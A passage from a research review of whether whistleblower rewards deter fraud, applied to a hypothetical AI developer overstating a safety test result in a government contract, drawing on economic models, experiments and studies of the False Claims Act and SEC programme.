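CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Whistleblowing Works* (2024) builds on Becker's theory to argue that whistleblowing "always wins" against corruption, because participants can make more by reporting a scheme than by staying in it. That may be true of a modestly paid employee who knows about a billion-dollar fraud, but it is much less likely for an engineer with a large equity package and evidence about a $24 million contract.

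### How large the reward should be

In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at Hebrew University, looks for the lowest whistleblower reward that deters a violation. He takes into account that reporting harms the whistleblower, that true reports sometimes fail and that rewards may attract false reports.

In Givati's model, the reward should rise with how much an employee stands to lose by reporting. For example, young employees at a start-up may need a larger reward than employees about to retire from a carmaker, because they have more of their careers to lose. Most engineers at AI developers are more like the start-up employees. The reward should also be larger when true reports are likely to fail, because people will otherwise not make them.

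More surprisingly, Givati finds that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. The law often sets a low sanction for a minor violation, so the chance of a report must be higher to deter it. But a larger reward can raise only the chance of a penalty, not its size. In the invented case, the developer gains $6 million from a lie. If the only penalty is SB 53's $1 million for a single violation, the developer would still profit even if it were certain to pay, so no bounty would be enough to deter it.

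His earlier paper, *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), compares rewards with hiring more investigators. Rewards work better when the risk of false reports is small. In that paper, the best reward does not always rise with the whistleblower's personal cost or with the risk of false reports. One plausible reason is that persuading a very reluctant witness may cost more than her information is worth, so the government would do better to spend the money on investigators.

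Casey and Niblett (2014), in *Noise Reduction*, argue for lower rewards. Suing takes time and money, which whistleblowers with weak evidence are less willing to spend than those with strong evidence. The cost therefore screens out weak cases, and Casey and Niblett find that raising costs and cutting rewards can often lead to better enforcement and less fraud. This works only if whistleblowers know how good their evidence is. An engineer with the log of an identical test probably does, but one with two results from slightly different tests may not, and a high cost could deter her even if she is right.

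The answer may also depend on why people report. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, leave rewards out of their model and ask how readily a regulator should act on tips and how heavily it should punish the companies it catches. They consider several psychological theories of why employees report, and the best policy differs from one to another. For example, an employee who wants to stop a danger might hesitate if her report could bankrupt the company, while one who wants revenge might welcome that. Heyes and Kapur find that maximum penalties are not generally the best policy, and neither is routinely pursuing every complaint, even if doing so costs nothing.

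### When a reward brings false reports

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, study the most common objection to bounties, that people will invent accusations to collect them. In their basic model, a company decides whether to break the law. One employee sees what it did and decides whether to file a case. A court then rules, sometimes wrongly. The employee gets a reward if the company loses and pays a penalty for a false accusation if it wins.

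The employee compares her odds of winning with the ratio of the penalty to the reward:

- She reports a guilty company if (chance of winning ÷ chance of losing) > (penalty ÷ reward).
- She reports an innocent company if the same condition holds with the odds of winning a false case.

A good programme sets the ratio of penalty to reward between the odds of winning with a false report and the odds of winning with a true one, so that only true reports are worth filing. Suppose courts convict 80% of guilty companies and 10% of innocent ones. The odds of winning are then 4 to 1 for a true report and 1 to 9 for a false one. With a reward of $2.5 million, the penalty for a false report would have to be worth between about $280,000 and $10 million. The employee would report every company if the penalty were lower, and would never report if it were higher.

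False reports also weaken deterrence, because a company that risks punishment even when it is honest has less reason to be honest. With a sanction of $12.5 million and these error rates, the developer would not tell any lie worth less than $10 million if its employee reported only real violations. If she always reported, whether or not there was a violation, that threshold would fall to $8.75 million.

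The difference is much larger when courts are bad at judging the evidence, as they might be with AI safety tests. If courts convicted 60% of guilty developers and 35% of innocent ones, true reports alone would still deter lies worth up to $7.5 million, including the $6 million lie in the invented case. If false reports came in as well, the threshold would fall to about $3.1 million and the developer would lie. Preventing false reports would take a penalty of at least $1.35 million, which many employees could not pay. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that large rewards must be backed by criminal sanctions, and that bounties are a poor idea in countries with unreliable courts.

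Retaliation sets a minimum for the reward. If reporting costs the engineer $1.38 million on average, as in the table, and courts convict 80% of guilty developers, she would need a reward of at least about $1.7 million to report, even with no penalty for losing. The researchers' rule of thumb is that the reward should equal the penalty for a false report plus twice the cost of retaliation. Here that is more than $2.76 million, slightly above what a 20% share would pay.

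The basic model is harsher on whistleblowers than the FCA, under which a whistleblower who loses normally pays the developer nothing. Buccirossi and colleagues also analyze a version in which a second court decides whether the whistleblower lied. Honest whistleblowers who lose then have less to fear, but the reward and the penalty still have to be balanced.

### Delay, secrecy and cover-ups

Even an honest whistleblower may report too late. In *Whistle Blowing*, Depoorter and De Mot (2006) use the FCA to study rewards that are a share of the money recovered. Because the recovery grows while the fraud continues, the whistleblower has a reason to delay reporting.

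In the invented case, the government loses about $167,000 a month, or $500,000 after tripling, so a 20% share grows by about $100,000 with each monthly invoice. After a year, the share would be worth about $1.2 million. Waiting another month would then pay unless the chance of a colleague filing first was more than about 8%. If each of the other 19 insiders had a 5% chance of filing during the two-year contract, the risk in any one month would be about 4%, so the engineer would do better financially to wait.

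Depoorter and De Mot think a race between whistleblowers can only partly solve the problem of delay, because stigma and the loss of job opportunities keep most potential rivals quiet. The person who is willing to report can therefore take her time. They also argue that letting relators sue alone weakens the government's bargaining position and makes it harder to weigh how one case might affect others. An award programme avoids the problems of relators suing alone, and an agency could reduce delay by paying less to people who delayed reporting.

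Managers can respond to a bounty too. Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng model a manager who discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, the manager shares the information at moderate rewards but withholds it at very high ones, so the defect may go unrepaired and there are fewer reports. An AI developer could similarly withhold information by limiting who sees test results. If it cut the number of insiders from 20 to five, and each had a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of exposure would fall from 64% to 23%. The restriction would also deprive its safety researchers of information they need.

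Developers might also avoid hiring people who seem likely to report. De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, describe this as a neglected drawback of rewards, because an employer may turn down the more productive candidate. Developers could easily identify applicants who have publicly criticised AI safety practices.

Companies often argue that bounties discourage employees from raising problems internally, where managers could fix them sooner. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, tested this with a survey of American adults. Participants imagined working for a carmaker that sold cars with illegal emissions. They could tell the company at once, or spend up to a month gathering evidence for the authorities and perhaps earn a reward. Among people whom a separate test identified as generally caring about others' welfare, 61%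 said they would always report internally, even if it meant losing the reward, compared with 46% of those who mainly pursued their own interests.

An earlier model by Iwasaki suggests that as the reward for going to the authorities grows, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then declines beyond a certain point and eventually stops. In the model, the best reward balances the harm that internal reports prevent against the deterrence that outside reports provide.

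Internal reporting is less useful when senior managers are responsible for the lie. Buccirossi and colleagues point out that a guilty company can offer the employee a promotion or a payment to keep quiet. If courts convict 80% of guilty companies, a developer facing a $12.5 million sanction would pay up to $10 million for silence, while an employee who would receive a $2.5 million reward after a conviction might accept $2 million. The reward would have to exceed the entire sanction to outbid the company, but the FCA pays at most 30% of the recovery. Buccirossi and colleagues advise that a bounty law should not require employees to report internally first.

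Their model has only one employee, though, and a developer with many potential whistleblowers would find it harder to buy their silence. At $2 million each, it could afford to silence only five of the 20 insiders. This gives a dishonest developer another reason to limit who sees the results.

### Whether money brings more reports

Laboratory experiments let researchers see both the wrongdoing and the decision to report it, which is rarely possible in real companies. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran an experiment with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They grouped 309 of the students into "firms" of one manager and two employees, and the rest played members of the public. The firms first did team exercises to build loyalty.

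A manager could then double the firm's shared fund by breaking the rules, which benefited the employees but took money from each member of the public. Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost them $2.50 and triggered an automatic fine for the manager. In half of the conditions, it also earned a $5 reward, so the employee netted $2.50.

The researchers also varied whether the public would learn that the manager's actions had cost it money, and whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The table shows how many employees were willing to report.

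| What the public knew and could do | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of its losses, could not send faces | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of its losses, could send faces | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of its losses, could not send faces | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of its losses, could send faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward raised reporting by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four settings and had no effect in the other. It did not make the public think less of whistleblowers, and no rewarded whistleblower got a frowning face. Each condition had only 20 to 34 employees, so the individual percentages are rough, but the three increases are too large for chance to explain easily.

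The exception could matter for AI. The public knew it had been harmed but could not respond to the whistleblower, much as when an agency keeps a tipster's name secret. Butler and colleagues did not design the experiment to explain this result, but one of their guesses is that employees already had a stronger moral reason to report when the victims knew about the harm, and that the money weakened it. If the result carries over to real cases, a confidential award programme might gain less from paying for reports of a well-known danger than a qui tam law, under which the whistleblower's name usually becomes public.

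The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the rules. They seemed to do so less often when employees could earn a reward, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Buccirossi and colleagues review several other experiments that looked at deterrence more directly. In Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, larger rewards brought more reports, and participants evaded less tax because they expected more reporting. Bigoni and colleagues found that rewarding the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess produced very high reporting rates and broke up the cartels. In a similar experiment, Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten found that rewards brought the most reports but did not lower prices. An engineer who had helped prepare the false figure would be in a similar position to the participants in the cartel experiments, who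 were reporting a scheme they belonged to.

### When payment crowds out moral motives

Economists say payment "crowds out" a moral motive when it makes people less willing to do something they would have done because it was right. If this happened often, a bounty could reduce the number of reports.

In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Feldman and Lobel used a series of experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards for reporting with three other legal approaches: protecting whistleblowers, requiring people to report, and making them liable if they did not. In some cases, offering a reward led to less reporting. However, the participants responded to invented scenarios, and people may be less willing to say in a survey that they would report for money than to do it when money is offered.

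The strongest evidence of crowding out comes from real workplaces. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Stefano Fiorin (2022) ran an experiment with employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education (2,040 of them, according to an earlier version of the paper). He asked them to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some could earn money for reporting an absence. Separately, some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, while others were guaranteed that the government would never see their reports.

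When reports could lead to penalties, 15% of employees who were offered no reward reported an absent colleague, compared with 10% of those who were offered one. When reports had no consequences, the reward doubled the rate from 6% to 12%. Fiorin concludes that many people think it wrong to take money for harming someone else.

An engineer's report would have consequences, so this result is a warning for AI bounties. But the Afghan employees were informing on individual colleagues, who were probably no richer than they were. A suit over a false safety claim mainly costs the company, and the engineer might see herself as protecting the public. Crowding out would be more likely if her evidence pointed to a teammate who had run the test badly.

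Agencies often pay only when a case is large enough, as the SEC does. According to Florida Atlantic University, Berger, Perreault and Wainberg examined in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* whether such a minimum makes people less likely to report smaller frauds. They found that financial incentives do discourage reporting in certain contexts. An AI programme that copied the SEC's rule, which requires sanctions above $1 million, would exclude every SB 53 case with a single violation, because the penalty cannot exceed that sum. Engineers might conclude that the government did not care about those cases.

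Some employees may respond as well to a reward that goes to someone else as to cash. Kelly, Lennard and Tian compared cash with these "prosocial" rewards in an experiment on internal reporting. People were more likely to report when offered a prosocial reward than when offered none, and prosocial rewards were no less motivating than cash, even though the whistleblower was financially worse off. A developer could try this cheaply, for example by donating to a charity of the employee's choice, but the donation would not replace her salary if she lost her job.

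Carrier Management (2015) reports that, in research at North Carolina State University and Bucknell University, strong anti-retaliation policies encouraged employees to report internally, while financial incentives did not necessarily change their behaviour, at least not right away. This supports Ganz and Koch's focus on protection, but only for internal reports, and an engineer who sues faces a larger risk than one who emails the compliance office.

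Overall, the experiments support paying for reports more than they support the fear that payment will backfire. Rewards usually increased reporting, and the clearest exception was paying people to inform on individual colleagues. Legislators could lower the risk of crowding out by aiming penalties at companies and accepting reports about small violations.

### Highly paid engineers and ambiguous test results

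None of these studies involved people like the engineers at a frontier AI developer. Butler and colleagues' participants earned $29 on average for 60 to 90 minutes, including a $10 fee for turning up. They decided whether to report for a net gain or loss of $2.50, with no risk to their careers. In Iwasaki's survey, 73% of those who would not otherwise have gone to the authorities said they would do so for $200,000. That is less than half the median annual pay of an Anthropic engineer, and the payment was hypothetical, so respondents risked nothing by saying yes.

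More seriously, the participants in most of these experiments knew that someone had broken the rules, as does the employee in Buccirossi and colleagues' model. An AI engineer with a 91% result and a 99% result from tests that used different requests may have no clear way to tell whether the higher figure was a lie, a mistake or a fair choice. If she thought there was only an even chance that it was false, her chance of success in the earlier calculation would fall from 50% to 25%. Her expected reward would be $625,000, less than half of her expected loss. She would need a reward of about $5.5 million to break even.

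Paying that much could also lead to sincere but mistaken reports. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who doubts that many people will fabricate tips to the SEC under penalty of perjury but worries that a large bounty could lead them to see honest conduct as suspicious. The researchers' remedy for false reports, punishing people who lie, would not stop an engineer who sincerely misread a test, and a harsher law might discourage careful colleagues who were right but uncertain.

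The study by Kelly and colleagues comes closest to this situation, because its participants were unsure whether misconduct had occurred. But it measured reports made inside an organisation, where a mistaken report can lead to a conversation instead of a lawsuit. A better test would give experienced machine-learning engineers realistic records of safety evaluations, some honest and some not, and vary the reward for reporting. It would need to count both the false claims the engineers caught and the honest developers they accused.

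Without such evidence, proposals for AI bounties tend to take their figures from finance. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, suggest paying 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, as the SEC does, and cite broad support in economics for rewards. The economic models support paying whistleblowers under certain conditions, but they do not produce that range. Givati found that none of the factors in the SEC's rules for setting awards matched the three that mattered in his model. Beri and Baker note that such models explain little about whistleblowers' motives, and most of the people in their 30 cases seem to have acted at least partly on moral grounds.

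## Field studies of who reports and whether misconduct falls

People who report real companies risk far more than laboratory participants do. Field studies can therefore show who comes forward when careers are at stake, but researchers can rarely identify the employees who knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, then excluded suits against small companies, suits that were dismissed, and suits settled for amounts small enough to suggest they were frivolous. For each remaining case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who first prompted the discovery. By that test, the whistleblower at the energy company Enron was the Texas edition of the *Wall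 Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the media or industry regulators (13% each), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Dyck and colleagues think employees expose more because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

Money also seemed to motivate employees to report fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in all other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from the government, so employees who expose fraud there are more likely to qualify for a relator's share. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for other differences between industries. Still, hospitals differ from banks and retailers in ways that are hard to control for. For example, nurses and doctors may feel a duty to patients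 that a bank clerk does not feel to shareholders.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that legal protection had a similar effect. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at public companies from retaliation, employees did not expose a noticeably larger share of frauds. The data end in 2004, however, so the law had little time to work. Auditors responded faster to a new accounting standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Their share of discoveries rose from 6% to 24%, which is encouraging for the draft Great American AI Act's proposal to use licensed auditors.

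Among employees who blew the whistle and gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly, though that figure comes from only 17 people. Whistleblowers who won qui tam suits received an average of $46.7 million, but that average excludes unsuccessful suits, and the defendants were some of the country's largest companies.

### Why they report

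Whistleblowers usually give moral reasons for reporting. In 2010 Kesselheim and colleagues studied 26 people who had filed qui tam suits against pharmaceutical companies. According to Beri and Baker, their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, and half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021) that nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Few had planned to sue until they saw how the company responded.

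These relators could all have earned a share of the recovery, so if their accounts are accurate, the chance of a reward had not replaced their moral motives. Someone who has sued for money, however, has a good reason to say they acted out of integrity.

The people who report misconduct are often those the company asked to carry it out. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* covers 41 complaints that companies had promoted drugs for unapproved uses. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were managers and five were outside doctors. The equivalent at an AI developer might be the sales team that put the 99% figure in the bid. They would know what the company had told the agency but might never have seen the 91% result. A good case could therefore need insiders from two departments.

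Beri and Baker looked at a wider range of industries. They drew 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, including what encouraged the person to report and what discouraged them. Where the evidence was unclear, they gave a range.

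| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Moral motive | at least 87% |
| Grudge | at least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Discouraged by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Discouraged by doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |

Only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. Most therefore had no reward to consider, so the low figure for financial motives does not mean that money is unimportant. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was about as common as fear of retaliation, which supports Ganz and Koch's view that agencies need the staff and expertise to follow up.

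The sample is also heavily biased towards famous, successful cases. An engineer who reported a false test result, got no response and went back to work would not appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. Neither would one who reported anonymously and stayed anonymous, which probably explains why only 13% of the sample sought anonymity. The bias could distort the other figures too, because journalists may prefer stories about principled people who suffer for speaking up. If so, moral motives and retaliation would be less common among ordinary whistleblowers than in the sample. Beri and Baker compared several sources to try to correct for flattering accounts, but they could not add the missing cases.

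They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a larger percentage than the SEC does, unless the sanctions are very high, because people at top developers may give up very lucrative careers. None of these studies surveyed staff at AI developers, so the recommendation is based on what those people could lose, not on evidence of how they would respond.

### Whether stock options keep employees quiet

Much of what AI engineers could lose by reporting misconduct is equity. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, so it may become worthless if a scandal lowers the share price.

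One study compared 663 companies that faced lawsuits for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011 with similar companies and with their own behaviour in other years. The sued companies gave ordinary employees options equal to 2.49% of all shares on average, compared with 1.62% at the similar companies, according to the finance publication CFO. Fortune (2017) reports that companies issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting. Those that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

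This pattern does not prove that managers were buying silence, because a company that inflates its share price also makes its options look more valuable and so has an ordinary reason to pay people with them. The accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" in a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*.

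Options might also encourage employees to join in the misconduct. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies manipulated their earnings more as they gave employees more options. They did this through business decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than accounting adjustments. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring.

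Equity can discourage reporting even when nobody intends it to. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. An engineer with $1 million in equity would lose $200,000 if its value fell that much, even if her employer never retaliated. A retaliation claim would not recover that money, because the loss would come from the exposure. Her colleagues would also lose money and might blame her. A bounty could make up for her loss, but not for theirs.

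A false claim in one $24 million contract would probably not lower a large developer's value by anywhere near 20%. The loss would be greater if the claim concerned the company's main model and customers began to doubt the company's other test results.

### Whether larger rewards bring better reports

Dey and colleagues tested the effect of rewards on real whistleblowers, using 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Congress sets the relator's percentage for the whole country, but three appeals courts made suits more valuable in their own regions:

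- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had not joined.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed relators to recover more than the damages they had alleged in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit upheld penalties far larger than the damages.

Dey and colleagues compared trial courts bound by each ruling with trial courts elsewhere, before and after the change. Courts where the rewards had grown received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated suits there for 36.5% longer on average, and larger shares of them ended in a settlement or won the department's support. They conclude that the larger rewards brought in useful information and not mainly weak claims.

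The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed in those regions at the same time. But the Ninth Circuit's ruling also gave the department a new reason to join suits, which was to stop relators and companies from agreeing on settlements that hurt the government. More intervention there might reflect that concern rather than better evidence. The researchers partly addressed this by looking at FCA cases that the department had started itself, where the effects were much smaller. Companies also sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement is an imperfect sign of merit.

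Larger rewards did not make employees less likely to raise the problem internally before suing. The estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. In Iwasaki's model, internal reporting declines once rewards become large enough, and these increases may have been too small to reach that point. The data also leave out problems that companies fixed before anyone sued.

Reporting internally rarely helped the employees who went on to sue. Of 897 who reported internally first, about 60% said the company ignored them, and only 6% said it opened an investigation. 37% said the company fired them. These figures come from the employees' own legal complaints, and an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue.

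Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers' later incomes with those of coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. Up to ten years after filing, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers could not see people's actual pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. This could hide a large loss if someone took a worse job but did not move.

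Against that loss, they estimate an expected reward of about $140,000:

Expected reward = 18.5% chance of settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% relator share

The expected reward is almost three years' pay for an ordinary employee, although the average successful relator waits four years for it. An engineer at a frontier developer would find the reward less attractive. If she earned $557,000, the median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic, losing 8.6% of her pay would cost her about $48,000 a year, and the expected reward would cover roughly three years of that loss.

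### Why recoveries do not measure deterrence

FCA recoveries, which supporters of bounties often cite, come from frauds that the law failed to prevent, so they don't show whether misconduct fell. The Justice Department puts total settlements and judgments under the act since 1986 at more than $85 billion, including the record $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025. If the threat of a qui tam suit deterred every fraud, recoveries would fall to zero. A record year could mean that more people reported fraud, that more companies committed it, or that a few cases ended in very large judgments.

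Two judgments made up more than a third of the 2025 total. The one against Janssen accounted for $1.6 billion and the one against the pharmacy company Omnicare for almost $1 billion, according to the law firm Steptoe. Janssen is still appealing, and the government had not yet collected anything from its judgment when the whistleblower group The Anti-Fraud Coalition published *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*.

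The totals also lag behind the misconduct. Most suits stay under seal for about two years, and litigation often continues for another year or more. A developer that began exaggerating its test results today might not appear in the figures until 2030.

Relators received about $330 million in fiscal 2025, or 6% of the $5.3 billion from qui tam cases. National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) notes that their awards fell by 31% even though total recoveries more than doubled. One possible reason is that the government had not yet decided some relators' awards. Leaving out the Janssen judgment raises the relators' share to about 9%, still well below the 15% statutory minimum that applies in most cases.

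*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2023) reports that relators received $4.23 billion of the $26.47 billion from health care suits completed by 2018, or 16%. The median payment was $250,000 per case, so a typical relator receives far less than the multimillion-dollar awards in the news.

### Whether Medicare fraud fell

Leder-Luis tried to measure deterrence directly by examining Medicare spending after whistleblowers sued. He chose four groups of suits, each concerning one type of alleged fraud, and used Medicare payment records from 1999 to 2016.

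Leder-Luis had the difficult task of estimating what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three of the groups, he looked for other types of Medicare spending that had grown in a similar way, even if in different years. He shifted those records in time to line them up, then combined them into a weighted average that closely tracked the suspect spending before the first suit. For the fourth group, he compared the accused hospitals with hospitals in other states. In each case, his estimate of the savings was the gap that opened over the five years after the first suit. Where patients switched to a different kind of care, he accounted for the change in its cost.

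| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox promoted for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Unnecessary hospital stays for spine procedures | $214 million | $281 million |
| Unnecessary hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |
| **Total** | **$1.9 billion** | **$18.9 billion** |

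On these estimates, savings were about ten times the settlements. By comparison, the government spent less than $108.5 million on health care whistleblower suits in 2018.

However, 92% of the savings come from the extra payments for costly patients. The other three groups saved about $1.46 billion on settlements of $987 million, or roughly $1.50 for each dollar of settlements. The figure for the extra payments is also the most doubtful. The first suit came in November 2002, and Leder-Luis says hospitals manipulated the formula Medicare used before 2004. If Medicare closed the loophole by changing its rules, spending would have fallen even if whistleblowers had done nothing more. The suits may have helped bring about the change, but Leder-Luis's method cannot separate their effect from that of the new rules.

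To test how much the result depended on his comparison groups, he assumed instead that the suspect spending would have stayed flat. The savings fell to $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. But he had picked the largest successful cases he could trace in the records, so a typical suit probably deters much less. Those cases represent about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower settlements. He also did not compare the FCA with a world without it, in which government investigators might have found some of the same frauds themselves.

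The effects reached beyond the companies that paid. Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, settled for $788 million over the extra payments, but such payments had totaled about $500 million a month across all hospitals, and they fell by more than half after the suits. Advocates of AI bounties hope for this kind of effect, in which one developer's punishment makes its competitors check their own claims.

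Leder-Luis also points out that the FCA bases relators' rewards on past losses, not on the fraud they prevent. A relator may therefore gain too little from suing over a small, steady fraud, even when it is worth stopping.

### Whether companies reported their finances more honestly

Accounting fraud is closer to false AI safety claims than Medicare billing fraud is, because it involves a company making false statements about itself. In a 2022 study, Berger and Lee examined whether the SEC's award programme, which began in 2011, made accounting fraud less likely. The programme covered all public companies in the United States at once, which left no obvious comparison group.

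State pension funds made it possible to compare companies. When a company lies to its shareholders and a state pension fund owns some of the shares, the lie may count as fraud against the state. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws that could reward people for reporting such fraud. Whistleblowers already had a financial incentive to report companies in which those states' funds had invested, so the SEC's programme changed less for these companies than for others.

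Undiscovered fraud can't be counted, so the researchers used the F-score, a formula that estimates the probability of accounting manipulation from a company's financial statements. Their sample covered more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth. When the SEC's programme began, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% more at the newly exposed companies than at the others. If about 11% of large public companies commit fraud, as one study suggests, a 17% fall would mean that roughly two in every hundred of them stopped committing fraud or never started.

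The state laws had a similar effect, reducing the probability by 11.5%. The reduction was larger where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives, which suggests that the money itself contributed to the drop.

The main weakness is the F-score, which measures warning signs. A company could show fewer of them because its business had changed. The programme was also part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. If other parts of the Act, or the economic recovery, affected the two groups of companies differently, the researchers could have mistaken that difference for an effect of whistleblowing. They did not estimate what the programme cost companies.

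According to the watchdog group POGO, Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used government records of 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for speaking up between 2003 and 2010. These companies misreported their finances less and avoided taxes less aggressively than similar companies for at least two years after the year of the complaint. Wilde told Newswise that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at them more closely.

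Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly, and unusually bad behaviour tends to return to normal. The SEC's awards also did not exist during the period, so Wilde's result is evidence that whistleblowers can change a company's behaviour, but it does not test the effect of paying them.

Whistleblowers may also make punishments more severe. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links their involvement to higher penalties for companies and longer prison sentences for executives. If whistleblowers cause the difference, a bounty would increase both the chance and the size of the punishment. But employees may be most willing to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavier penalties anyway.

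### What could carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that employees learn about misconduct through their ordinary work. Employees may matter even more at an AI developer than at the companies Dyck and colleagues studied. In that sample, people other than employees exposed 83% of the frauds, often by studying accounts that public companies have to publish. An outsider who doubts the 99% figure has no equivalent accounts to study.

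The type of lie would also matter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading* (2020) notes that whistleblowers are effective against fraud involving falsified documents and many people, but may struggle to prove insider trading, which one person can often do without leaving a paper trail. The invented case is more like document fraud, since the test left a log and a whole team knew the result. It would be much harder to prove that a manager privately told one engineer to stop testing before the results got worse.

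Like the laboratory participants, real whistleblowers usually knew what they had found. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. The field studies therefore provide little evidence about how a reward would affect an engineer who was unsure whether a figure was false.

The estimates of deterrence are harder to apply to AI safety claims. Leder-Luis could follow Medicare spending month by month because every suspect treatment produced a bill. A weak safeguard produces no such record and may cause no visible harm for years before it contributes to a disaster. Counting incidents before and after a bounty law would therefore be a poor measure of whether developers had become more honest.

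The Botox case shows why harm could be the wrong thing to measure. Whistleblowers accused the manufacturer, Allergan, of promoting the drug for headaches without enough evidence. About two months after Allergan settled, the FDA approved Botox for migraines, and spending on the drug did not fall. A developer could likewise claim that a safeguard works before testing it properly and later turn out to be right, but the claim would still have been dishonest when it was made.

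A better measure would be the gap between the results developers publish and those independent testers get from the same model on the same test. If the average gap shrank after a bounty took effect, and shrank less for developers the law did not cover, that would be reasonable evidence of deterrence. But Berger and Lee compared more than 1,800 companies, and very few developers train frontier models. With so few, a new head of safety at one company could change the average as much as the law did.

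## Court records of weak and copied whistleblower suits

Critics of qui tam suits make three complaints that often get merged. Some suits are frivolous because the company did nothing wrong. Others are parasitic, meaning the fraud was real but the relator only repeated what the government or the public already knew. Others are sound, but the government would rather not pursue them, perhaps because it likes the contractor or fears what a trial would reveal.

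In the invented case, a stranger who has no evidence but accuses the developer of faking the 99% figure brings a frivolous suit, and dismissing it protects an honest developer. Someone who sues after reading about the 91% result in a newspaper brings a parasitic suit. Dismissing that suit saves the government a relator's share, but the developer may escape punishment if nobody else sues. The engineer with the test log brings a sound suit, but the agency that bought the model may still want her to stop, and dismissing her suit protects a dishonest developer.

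### The copied indictment

Parasitic suits became notorious through *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943). Electrical contractors around Pittsburgh had colluded on bids for federally funded public works projects. After a grand jury indicted them, they pleaded no contest and paid $54,000 in fines. A man named Marcus then brought a qui tam suit over the same bids, and the government accused him of copying its indictment. The Supreme Court upheld a judgment of $315,000, half of which went to Marcus, because nothing in the Act required a relator to contribute new information. The Court also pointed out that the government's half was almost three times the fines.

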